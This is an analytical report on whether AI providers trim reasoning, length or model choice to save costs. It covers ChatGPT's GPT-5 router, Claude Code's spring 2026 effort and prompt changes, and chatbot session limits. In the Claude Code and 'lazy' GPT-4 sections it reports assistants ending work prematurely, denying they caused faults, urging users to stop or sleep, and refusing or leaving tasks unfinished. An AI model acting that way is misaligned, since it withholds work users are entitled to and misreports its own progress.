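Operators can also pay for extra length because of how their customers write. In the experiment by Alavi and colleagues, impolite prompts drew longer replies, though most of those prompts were merely direct, such as "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder." The 401 people who rated a sample of the replies saw no significant difference in quality. The effect on length was small, and a prompt's politeness and length together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in reply length.

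About a fifth of the original prompts were already polite, so the researchers' upper estimate of OpenAI's extra revenue falls from $11 million a month to nearly $9 million for the actual mix of prompts. Operators have some control over length. When Alavi and colleagues asked for answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens to one question, they got 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. That is too imprecise to fix a bill in advance but probably good enough for a rough budget. A hard token limit would cap the cost but might cut an answer off.

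Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put 570 multiple-choice questions to four models in seven tones, from flattering to threatening, and repeated the test ten times. These are the average output tokens for three of the tones:

| Model | Neutral | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 270 | 277 | 223 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,216 | 1,366 | 1,199 |
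| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 800 | 939 | 725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1,222 | 2,195 | 1,652 |

The researchers report that average answer length varied by up to 44.3 percent, with the longest average as the baseline. With the shortest as the baseline, Flash-Lite wrote 80 percent more for the polite prompt than for the neutral one. No model's accuracy varied by more than three percentage points.

Polite prompts produced longer answers here, the opposite of what Alavi and colleagues found. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because the prompts mixed tone with instructions about length. The rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text", the neutral one asked for a single letter, and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites another study, by Sato, in which polite prompts drew more detailed answers. Buyers pay for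 length they did not choose, but effects this inconsistent do not look like a pricing strategy.

### Preference, revenue or fewer follow-ups

If a flat-fee app stays wordy even though a few lines in its system prompt could cut the cost, that is evidence against a simple cost explanation, unless the longer answers prevent follow-up questions. YapBench does not show how wordy the apps are, because Borisov and colleagues queried the models directly, without the apps' system prompts.

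Wordiness in a flat-fee app is weak evidence against a revenue motive, because the same model may also serve operators who pay by the token, and a habit that is profitable there could carry over to the app. But OpenAI advertises to those operators that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks in fewer tokens, which suggests that it expects efficiency to win business. None of these studies shows that a provider lengthened its answers to earn more.

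A plausible reason for some long answers is that they prevent follow-up questions. A short explanation beside a line of code may save the user from having to ask for one. Jupiter's diameter is less likely to help someone who asked only which planet is largest, and a long guess at what an unclear message means may lead to another turn.

Human preference is the best-supported explanation for long answers, because researchers have found a bias toward length in reward models and judges. It is still unknown how much of a commercial assistant's wordiness this preference explains. A provider could find out by training two copies of a model, one with a reward model corrected for length, and comparing their replies. An outsider could test for a revenue motive by comparing the same model's replies in a subscription app and under token billing, but would need to know the instructions and settings in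 both. It would be suspicious if default replies were longer only where customers pay by the token, but internal documents citing revenue as the reason would be much stronger evidence.

To test whether long answers save follow-up questions, a provider would have to shorten replies for a random group of users, then count how many further questions they ask and how many problems they solve. If they asked more questions than other users, the extra text had been saving turns. If they asked no more questions and solved just as many problems, the extra text had been padding, whatever the reason for it.

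## ChatGPT's automatic choice of model, August to December 2025

OpenAI automated the choice between cheaper and more expensive models in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Four months later it removed the automatic choice for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures on how the launch changed people's use of the expensive models, so the evidence is not limited to users' impressions.

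### How the router worked

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models under one name. A fast, efficient model answered most questions, and a slower one, GPT-5 Thinking, reasoned at length before answering. Software called a router chose which model received each message. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. Writing "think hard about this" could trigger GPT-5 Thinking, and paying users could also select it manually.

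OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from real use: when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not name cost as a signal, but it did not present the list as complete.

A router can still learn to cut costs from these signals. If people prefer an immediate answer to a better one that takes a minute, preference rates will push the router towards the fast model, which is also the cheaper one. Switching provides a signal only from people who know they can switch models. Measuring correctness would compensate for both problems, but only on questions whose answers OpenAI can check.

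### What a money-saving router would do

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that they resented the loss of control and that some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. A cost motive was also easy to suspect, because some of the models behind the name were weaker and cheaper than others. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, so some of the poor answers may have come from bugs. Within a week, it added a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users.

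*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses routing as a game between a provider that wants to spend as little as possible and a user who wants a solution quickly. The provider chooses between a standard model and a reasoning model, and if the chosen model fails, the user can ask again or give up. In nearly all cases, the provider does best by sticking with one model rather than switching after a failure. The provider and the user may rank the models differently, in which case the provider may not choose the model the user would prefer. Under some conditions, the provider saves money by slowing its models down, which leaves the user worse off.

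An invented example shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose the fast model costs 1 unit per attempt and solves a hard question 5 percent of the time, while the reasoning model costs 10 units and solves it 80 percent of the time. If users keep asking until they succeed, the fast model costs 1/0.05 = 20 units per question and the reasoning model 10/0.80 = 12.5, so even a miserly provider would choose reasoning. But some users give up, as callers do. If a share g of them try again after each failure, the costs become

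1/(1 − 0.95g) for the fast model and 10/(1 − 0.2g) for the reasoning model.

The fast model is then cheaper unless about 97 percent of users try again. A router built only to minimise cost would therefore send almost every hard question to the fast model, even though it usually fails on them.

### Reasoning became more common

Soon after GPT-5 launched, Altman reported that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, had expected people who never knew there was a menu of models to benefit from getting more reasoning.

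If these are shares of messages, and a reasoning reply costs ten times as much as a fast one, the average cost of answering a free user's message rose by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 times the cost of a fast reply. For Plus users, it rose from 1.63 to 3.16 times. The increases were probably smaller if Altman was counting people who used a reasoning model at least once.

But OpenAI replaced the models when it introduced the router. It reported that GPT-5 with thinking did better than its predecessor o3 while writing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens. At the same price per token, a 50 percent saving would reduce the rise for free users to about 17 percent, and an 80 percent saving would eliminate it. Altman's figures are good evidence that the router did not, on the whole, steer people away from reasoning, but they don't show whether OpenAI designed GPT-5 as a whole to be cheaper to run.

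Some users may also have lost out even if the average user did not. A subscriber who had always picked a reasoning model might now get the fast one by leaving the menu on "Auto". Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, found GPT-5 "somewhat arbitrary" about which problems were hard, and thezvi quotes an example that it treated as easy about two-thirds of the time. Such users could be right to suspect that a particular answer came from a cheaper, weaker model, even if they were wrong about the router's overall effect.

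### The withdrawal for Free and Go

OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in the series, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Subscribers to Plus and to Pro, the most expensive plan, kept automatic switching.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* gave the reason for the change as "To maximize choice". But free users could already select Thinking, so the change removed one option and added none. It did give them more control in one respect, because they would no longer have to wait for reasoning they had not requested.

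OpenAI gave the magazine WIRED a different reason, saying that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It added that the router might return once the technology had improved. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder, which relays both accounts, adds that sending more questions to expensive models costs OpenAI money.

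Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents saving money as the reason for the change. It shows that the new default was cheaper, but cites no document or insider as evidence that this was why OpenAI chose it. Gizmodo infers that OpenAI was counting on people not to check which model they were using.

The December change probably made little difference to people in distress, though both outlets also worried about its effect on them. The router had been passing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, but OpenAI ended that practice on 3 October. It said that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled such conversations just as well as GPT-5 Thinking and would respond more quickly.

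### People who keep the default

Before the router, under 1 percent of free use involved a reasoning model. If the share returned to that level after December, free users' use of reasoning models fell by about six-sevenths, although any of them could have kept using one with a few clicks.

Some of those people were no doubt glad to have a faster answer, but others would have waited if they had known what they were missing. According to The Decoder, most users do not know that ChatGPT contains models of different ability, and those who do often cannot tell which one suits a question. The fast model's answer looks complete, and users have no second answer to compare it with.

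It is harder to say how much worse the answers became. OpenAI's launch figures compare GPT-5's ordinary answers with GPT-4o's and its reasoned answers with o3's, so they do not measure this. Answers to simple factual questions may be no worse without reasoning. The worse answers would go to people with difficult questions, who may also be the least able to recognise a wrong answer.

### ChatGPT's defaults in 2026

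OpenAI did not restore automatic switching for Free and Go users in 2026, and in September it withdrew it from Plus and Pro as well:

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, with Thinking by hand | Automatic switching |
| March 2026 | Instant, with Thinking by hand on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini | Automatic switching as a setting |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for thinking |
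| September 2026 | No change | No automatic switching, except for safety |

TechRadar found that the setting for paying users was on by default in the spring. OpenAI gave no reason for retiring it. OpenAI had already shortened the standard thinking time for paying users in January and February, citing a preference for faster responses. Anthropic similarly lowered the default effort in its programming tool Claude Code that spring. In January OpenAI also reduced thinking time on the "Extended" setting by mistake, so subscribers who had chosen more thinking got less of it for 25 days.

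In December 2026, the default for Free and Go users was still a Luna model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the default as GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, although the October release notes had announced a move to GPT-6 Luna. The help page says Think also runs on GPT-5.6 Luna. Pressing the button gives that model more time but does not switch to a larger one.

A default model that is cheap to run is not necessarily bad. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a test on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were 62 percent less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, and 68 percent less common with the larger Sol. Free users therefore got much more reliable answers than before, though Luna's answers still contained errors about a fifth more often than Sol's. OpenAI also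 made the alternative easier to notice. The announcement shows a box headed "Get smarter answers", which offers free users deeper reasoning or an upgrade to Plus.

### Cost, speed and engagement

A fast model costs less to run, responds sooner and, if WIRED's source is right, leads more people to return each day. Any one of these benefits would have given OpenAI a reason to remove the router, and the removal changed ChatGPT's behaviour in the same way whatever the motive.

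Keeping users engaged can conflict with cutting costs, because every active free user adds to the computing bill. A company that wanted only to save money would not mind losing some of them. If falling daily use prompted OpenAI to remove the router, it was trying to keep users who cost it money. They can still be worth keeping, because some will subscribe and others will see ads, which OpenAI shows only on the Free and Go plans. In August 2026 OpenAI gave both plans unlimited text chats, which suits a service funded by advertising but does not show that it had advertising in mind when it removed the router.

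The differences between plans may also point to a cost motive. In December 2025 OpenAI kept automatic reasoning for the customers who paid most, but people who pay for ChatGPT may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. The withdrawal from Plus and Pro in September 2026 fits either a general dislike of waiting or a wish to save on flat subscriptions. Business customers still have automatic reasoning, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, and it can count against a limited reasoning allowance even when the user has selected Instant. A company worried about costs might keep the feature on a plan with such a limit, but business customers also differ from those on other plans.

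Users' preference for speed also depends on how much OpenAI spends on speed. A provider can shorten the wait by skipping the reasoning or by paying for faster computing. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a faster version of its GPT-6 Astra model for long tasks and programming, and the $500-a-month plan is the only Pro plan that includes it. Free users who seem to prefer Instant are choosing between a quick answer and reasoning at the speed OpenAI is willing to provide for free, so even a genuine preference can reflect OpenAI's decision about cost.

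## Claude Code's lower effort and word limits in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool. In it, Claude reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, often for long stretches without supervision. From early March 2026 users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April the company traced the complaints to three changes of its own in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

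| In force | What changed | Reasons Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Long waits and heavy token use |
| 26 March to 10 April | Claude Code dropped old reasoning from sessions left idle, by mistake on every later turn | Faster and cheaper resumption |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages | A wordy new model |

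The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline without a pattern. They altered settings, software or instructions, not the models themselves, and developers who called the models directly saw no change.

### Medium effort as the default

Claude Code sends a reasoning effort level with each request. In February, Anthropic set the default to high for a new model, Opus 4.6. Some users then found that Claude occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that this used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It also made usage limits last longer.

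Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called medium effort a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users". Cost was therefore an acknowledged part of the decision, although Cherny didn't say whose cost he meant.

Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so they are mainly constrained by the usage limit. Lower effort saves Anthropic money only if the subscriber doesn't reach that limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units and a task takes 2 units at high effort and 1 at medium. Someone with 30 tasks uses 60 units at high effort and 30 at medium, so Anthropic saves half the computing. Someone with 150 tasks uses all 100 units either way, but finishes 100 tasks at medium effort instead of 50. The heaviest users therefore got more work for the same fee, provided the work was still good.

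Anthropic told Max and Team subscribers about the new default, and how to change it, in the release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. According to Cherny, Claude Code also showed a dialog that let users opt out, and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. After complaints, Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users still kept the medium setting.

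The fact that these users kept medium effort is weak evidence that they preferred it, because few can have known how much better Claude would do at high effort. One user who replied to Cherny had learned of the new default only after the quality "nosedived", and put the damage at perhaps a day's work. Pro subscribers could not change the setting in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, a related tool for office work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

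Anthropic reversed the change after customers said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks. According to the 7 April entry in its *Changelog*, Anthropic restored high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through an API key or a cloud service. The entry doesn't mention individual Pro and Max subscribers, but by 23 April Anthropic said that every user had a default of high or above.

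A company watching its costs might well restore high effort first for customers who pay by the token, since they pay for the extra thinking. But according to the same entry, medium effort had applied to those customers too, so they bought fewer tokens. A shortage of chips or a wish for shorter waits would explain that, but a wish for more revenue would not.

### Reasoning lost from idle sessions

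Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. A long session becomes expensive to resume after a break, because by then the provider has deleted the cached copy of the text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token session after an hour and the next message uses up a significant share of their limit, especially on the Pro plan.

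At Anthropic's usual caching prices, reading the 900,000 tokens before the cache expires costs the same as 90,000 ordinary tokens. After it expires, reading them again and storing them for another hour costs the same as 1.8 million ordinary tokens, or 20 times as much.

Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model had to process the whole history again anyway, so a shorter history would make the first reply cheaper and faster. Claude Code was supposed to do this once and then go back to keeping all the reasoning. Because of a bug, it sent the instruction to drop old reasoning with every later request, so the model kept only its most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude also lost the reasoning behind its approach to that task and carried on working without it.

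The change was meant to save tokens, but the bug made these sessions more expensive as well as worse. Dropping reasoning changed the text that the provider had cached, so later requests could not use the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions, and that speed was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic's summary of the change does mention only speed, but its fuller explanation also mentions the cost to users of resuming a session. The tokens processed when a session resumes count against a subscriber's limit and take up Anthropic's chips, so reducing them would have benefited both the subscriber and Anthropic. It is not possible to tell from Anthropic's account which benefit mattered more.

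Even without the bug, Claude would have lost some of its earlier reasoning after a break. Anthropic describes a dialog explaining the effort change but mentions no notice about this change. It was more open about the same expense on 4 April, when it added a hint for Pro users who return to a session after the cache has expired. The *Changelog* says the hint shows roughly how many tokens the next message will send uncached. Users can then decide whether continuing the old conversation is worth that many tokens.

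Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", which helps explain why its tests missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. Idle sessions are normal for some customers. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 open when the account came out. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

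### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The company says the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten the output through training, changes to how the product displays thinking, and the system prompt. A line added to the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Final responses could be longer if the task required more detail, but the 25-word limit had no such exception.

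The line passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3 percent worse with the line than without it. Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release.

This is unusually good evidence that an instruction to be brief can harm an assistant's work, because the comparison isolated the instruction and gave similar results for two models. But the evidence comes from a single evaluation, which Anthropic does not name, and the other evaluations apparently showed no such drop. Anthropic also says the instruction caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes.

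A loss of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of its tests and an engineer tries each version of the prompt on n separate tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

A drop of three percentage points is twice the standard error only with about 1,900 tasks or more. Running the same tasks repeatedly on both versions would reduce the number needed, but a few hundred tasks run once could easily miss the drop.

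Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter messages led to worse code. One plausible reason is that the text between tool calls informs the user but also stays in the conversation history, where Claude builds on it. Limiting that text can therefore remove part of Claude's reasoning, much as a length penalty in training can.

The direct saving from such a limit is probably modest. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, has published records of how programmers use these tools. On average, each call to a Claude model involved 194,361 tokens of earlier text, 8,479 of new text and 690 of output. If the earlier text is all cached at a tenth of the normal price and output costs five times the normal price, the call costs

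19,436 + 8,479 + 3,450 = 31,365 units,

and output accounts for 11 percent. That output would include code and reasoning as well as messages to the user, so a word limit affects only part of the 11 percent. A small share can still be worth saving across millions of calls, and many programmers would rather read less. But the possible saving was small beside the cost of failed work.

A Reddit user cited by InfoQ reported that the prompt still contained brevity instructions after the reversal, though these may have been separate instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove. The user wrote a script to counteract them and found that Claude's work improved. But the script also told Claude to reread its sources, which could have helped by itself.

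### What one engineer's logs recorded

The best-known outside evidence appeared before Anthropic's account. In early April, an analysis posted on the code-sharing site GitHub concluded that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the poster as Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The underlying log analysis is benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the text from the records of one engineer, Ben Vanik.

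The records cover four projects between 30 January and 1 April. They contain 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. These are some of the measures:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
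| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also wrote a script that searched Claude's final messages for more than 30 phrases and made Claude continue working when it found one. It intervened 173 times between 8 and 25 March. The analysis classes 73 of these cases as Claude saying it had not caused a fault, 40 as asking permission to continue, and 18 as proposing a "good stopping point" or similar. In smaller groups of cases, Claude cited "known limitations" or said the session was getting long.

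These phrases look like premature closure, and Vanik lost time because of them. But the script counts phrases, which doesn't show whether Claude was right. It treats "existing bug" as an excuse every time, although another programmer on Hacker News said Claude had correctly identified existing faults. The listed types add up to 149, not 173. The analysis also emphasises that the script never intervened before 8 March, but it gives no date for the script's creation. According to the analysis, Vanik added each phrase after a particular incident, so the script may not have existed before then.

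The fall in reading before editing is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a list of phrases, but Vanik's work also changed a lot over the same weeks. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Judging by the percentages, there were about 1,200 edits in the early period and 14,900 in the last, so the better early results come from a much smaller sample of probably different work.

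The analysis argues that shallow thinking wasted enormous amounts of computing because Claude had to redo work it had got wrong. It reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March while Vanik typed about the same number of prompts. But the February figures cannot be complete, because they show 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests, and every prompt normally needs at least one request. Hasty attempts can use more resources than careful ones once the repeats are counted, as in call centres, but Vanik's logs don't show how often this happened.

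### Hidden reasoning and reduced reasoning

Vanik's analysis linked the decline to a change that Anthropic introduced gradually between 5 and 12 March, which hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. Claude still reasoned as before, but the logs on the user's computer no longer contained the reasoning text. When Claude analysed those logs, it might have mistaken the missing text for a lack of reasoning.

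This answers only part of the analysis. Vanik had noticed that each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length correlates with the length of the reasoning at 0.97, and he used it to estimate the length of reasoning he could not see. More importantly, the estimated median length had already fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, when none of the reasoning was hidden, and the number of files read per edit had also fallen by then.

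The earliest of Anthropic's three changes dates from March, so they cannot explain a decline that began in mid-February. Cherny suggested another cause, adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. Vanik's baseline for reasoning ends on 8 February, so the comparison may partly be between an older model and a newer one that thinks less by design. A model that needs less thinking isn't necessarily worse.

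But adaptive thinking had problems of its own. Cherny later looked at five sessions that another user had reported. All had run at high effort, so the new default had not caused the errors. Posting as bcherny, he wrote in a follow-up that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off until Anthropic had investigated. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results. The account of 23 April doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

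The user who wrote the analysis said in the same discussion as Cherny that Claude had performed badly even at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. He concluded that Anthropic was secretly limiting thinking on subscription plans. Others in the discussion described Claude urging them to finish for the day or complaining that it had used too many tokens, and one suspected a hidden instruction to end sessions early. These comments date from 6 April, ten days before the word limits were introduced, so the limits cannot have caused this behaviour. Another user, whom Claude had told to go to bed, had mentioned a deadline to it, which may have prompted the advice.

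Anthropic's account confirms that users were right about a decline in March and April, but not the rest of Vanik's analysis. Other measurements from the period are no clearer. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the affair, reports that a daily benchmark of Claude Code showed nothing unusual in early April. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality, but it doesn't give the method. It also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1, which is hardly any decline.

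### Was Anthropic short of computing capacity?

Token use was a stated consideration in all three changes and was also a routine concern in Claude Code's development. On 2 April, for example, Anthropic shortened the snippets of text that Claude quotes to mark where an edit goes, and the *Changelog* lists fewer output tokens as the benefit. Users have no reason to object to that kind of saving.

Many users inferred that Anthropic had cut Claude's thinking because it was running out of chips. They had reason to think capacity was short. Nolan lists outages, tighter usage limits at peak hours and fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals had. OpenAI's revenue chief also said in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Later in April, Anthropic showed some new customers a $20 plan without Claude Code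 and called this a test on about 2 percent of sign-ups. It told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

Anthropic said the change to lower effort had nothing to do with limited computing or with Mythos, a larger model it was testing at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). It also said in its account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true if degrading means secretly substituting a weaker model, but Anthropic knowingly chose a default that scored slightly lower in its own tests, and many users would call that degrading the product.

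*The Claude Code Nerf* argues on economic grounds that cost was the motive. Vanik's usage in March would have cost an estimated $42,121 at list prices, about 105 times the $400 he paid in subscriptions. The commentary concludes that no subscription could cover the thinking such users want, so providers will quietly reduce it. The gap between the two figures shows why Anthropic would want to restrain its heaviest users. But list prices are not Anthropic's costs, and few subscribers run dozens of agents. The commentary also wrongly says that no release note mentioned the change in effort.

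Vanik's analysis seems to offer more direct evidence of rationing, but that evidence depends on two hours with little data. The analysis reports that the length of Claude's reasoning varied much more by hour of the day after Anthropic hid the reasoning, and attributes this to the load on Anthropic's chips. The median length in the hour with the longest reasoning was 8.8 times that in the hour with the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. But the two highest medians come from hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, while every other hour has hundreds. Without those two hours, the ratio is again 2.6. Reasoning was also longer during American working hours than outside them, the opposite of what users who blamed daytime traffic expected.

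Anthropic's later decisions also fit poorly with a severe shortage. It restored high effort in April, set an even higher default for Opus 4.7 and reset every subscriber's usage limits while its infrastructure was still under strain. If it had enough computing capacity to do this in April, a shortage probably hadn't forced it to choose medium effort in March. The shortage may still have influenced that choice, and the anger of paying customers may have made the extra computing worth paying for.

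On the available evidence, Anthropic lowered effort partly to save tokens, but nobody outside the company has shown that a shortage was the reason. Plans or messages that tied the new default to a capacity target would settle that question. InfoQ also reports complaints from some Reddit users about another possible way to save money, which Anthropic's account does not address. They say Claude Code hands parts of a job to Haiku, a much cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. Delegating simple searches to a small model can be sensible, but users who don't know about it cannot check whether the delegated parts were simple.

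### Testing and defaults after April

Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial and a gradual release. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and a new account on X would explain product decisions. These measures should make another accidental loss of intelligence less likely. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked Anthropic to tell users about each new instruction, but the measures don't commit it to doing so.

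For a time Anthropic kept the default effort levels high. Its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommended extra-high effort for most programming and described low and medium as options for narrow tasks or for people concerned about cost or speed. Opus 4.8 defaulted to high effort at its release in May (Anthropic, 2026).

Medium later returned as the default on some models. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists medium as the default for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high for most others. This is the closest parallel to the March change, but Anthropic documented the default and didn't lower the effort of a model people already relied on. Medium effort on a newer model may also produce better work than high effort on an older one. In the Claude app, the menu marks each model's default, and Anthropic warns on a help page that higher effort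 uses up usage limits faster.

Anthropic has also become more specific about what low effort looks like. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to raise the effort if Claude skips a file, doesn't run the tests or stops partway through reorganising the code. Vanik complained of much the same faults, and some of them are premature closure. The advice helps users who notice the fault, but they may not discover a skipped test until the code fails.

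Vanik could only estimate how many tokens Claude spent on thinking when the text was hidden, and in his analysis he asked Anthropic to report the number. By late 2026 the API included it with each response. Developers who record it can now see whether thinking has fallen and compare the date of any drop with changes in the quality of Claude's work.

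## Whether chatbots discourage or invite another message

Some of the programmers who complained about Claude Code in April 2026 suspected a hidden instruction to end sessions early. Other chat assistants have also cut work or conversations short, and in most of these cases the company has given some explanation. Some chatbots instead press people to stay when they try to leave, which a company concerned only with its computing bill would not want.

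### Limits on turns and messages

In February 2023 Microsoft limited the new chatbot in its Bing search engine to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said it set the limits because very long sessions could confuse the model. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. Microsoft also said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

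The session limit also reduced computation, whatever its purpose. If each turn adds 400 tokens, the model processes 490,000 tokens of history in one conversation of 50 turns, but 40,000 in ten conversations of five turns. Microsoft's stated reason doesn't explain the daily limit, because starting a new session already clears the text that confused the model. Cost, a shortage of chips or caution about a new product could each explain it. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reports that by 7 March users had about eight turns per session and 120 per day. Such a quick increase looks more like Microsoft relaxing a precaution than keeping to a fixed budget.

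OpenAI has tied message limits to money more openly. When it began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it let free users turn them off "in exchange for fewer daily free messages" (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*), so users could see the trade-off and choose. The same announcement says that the Free and Go plans need significant infrastructure and that ads help pay for it.

Reaching a limit doesn't always end the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that from March 2026, paying users who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking could continue with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and weaker model.

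### The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 was refusing tasks or leaving them unfinished. OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional". In a second post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, it said that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice this.

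In January 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness" and write code more thoroughly (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*). In February, Sam Altman said ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

OpenAI therefore acknowledged the fault, but did not identify its cause in these statements. The November update could have caused the laziness, but if the December reply was accurate, no later update did. Cost may also have contributed indirectly. The January announcement mentions lower prices as one reason operators had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. A model built to be cheaper may also be less thorough, but nobody has shown that this happened.

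Making the model lazy on purpose would have been a poor way to save money. Someone who receives half a program will usually ask for the rest, and the model then has to process the conversation again. Operators who paid by the token would also have paid OpenAI for the code the model left out.

### Claude's advice to get some sleep

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by May 2026 hundreds of Reddit users had said Claude told them to go to bed. One user said Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning. Some people found the advice thoughtful, and others found it annoying. One theory was that Anthropic wanted to save computing power by discouraging long conversations.

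Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person has used it, and because Anthropic had recently made a large deal for more computing capacity. Neither argument is conclusive. A model could learn to end every long conversation without this information, and replies still cost money even with extra capacity.

The messages are better evidence against the theory. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight", so its earlier advice had not ended the conversation, and Claude had to generate another reply each time it repeated it.

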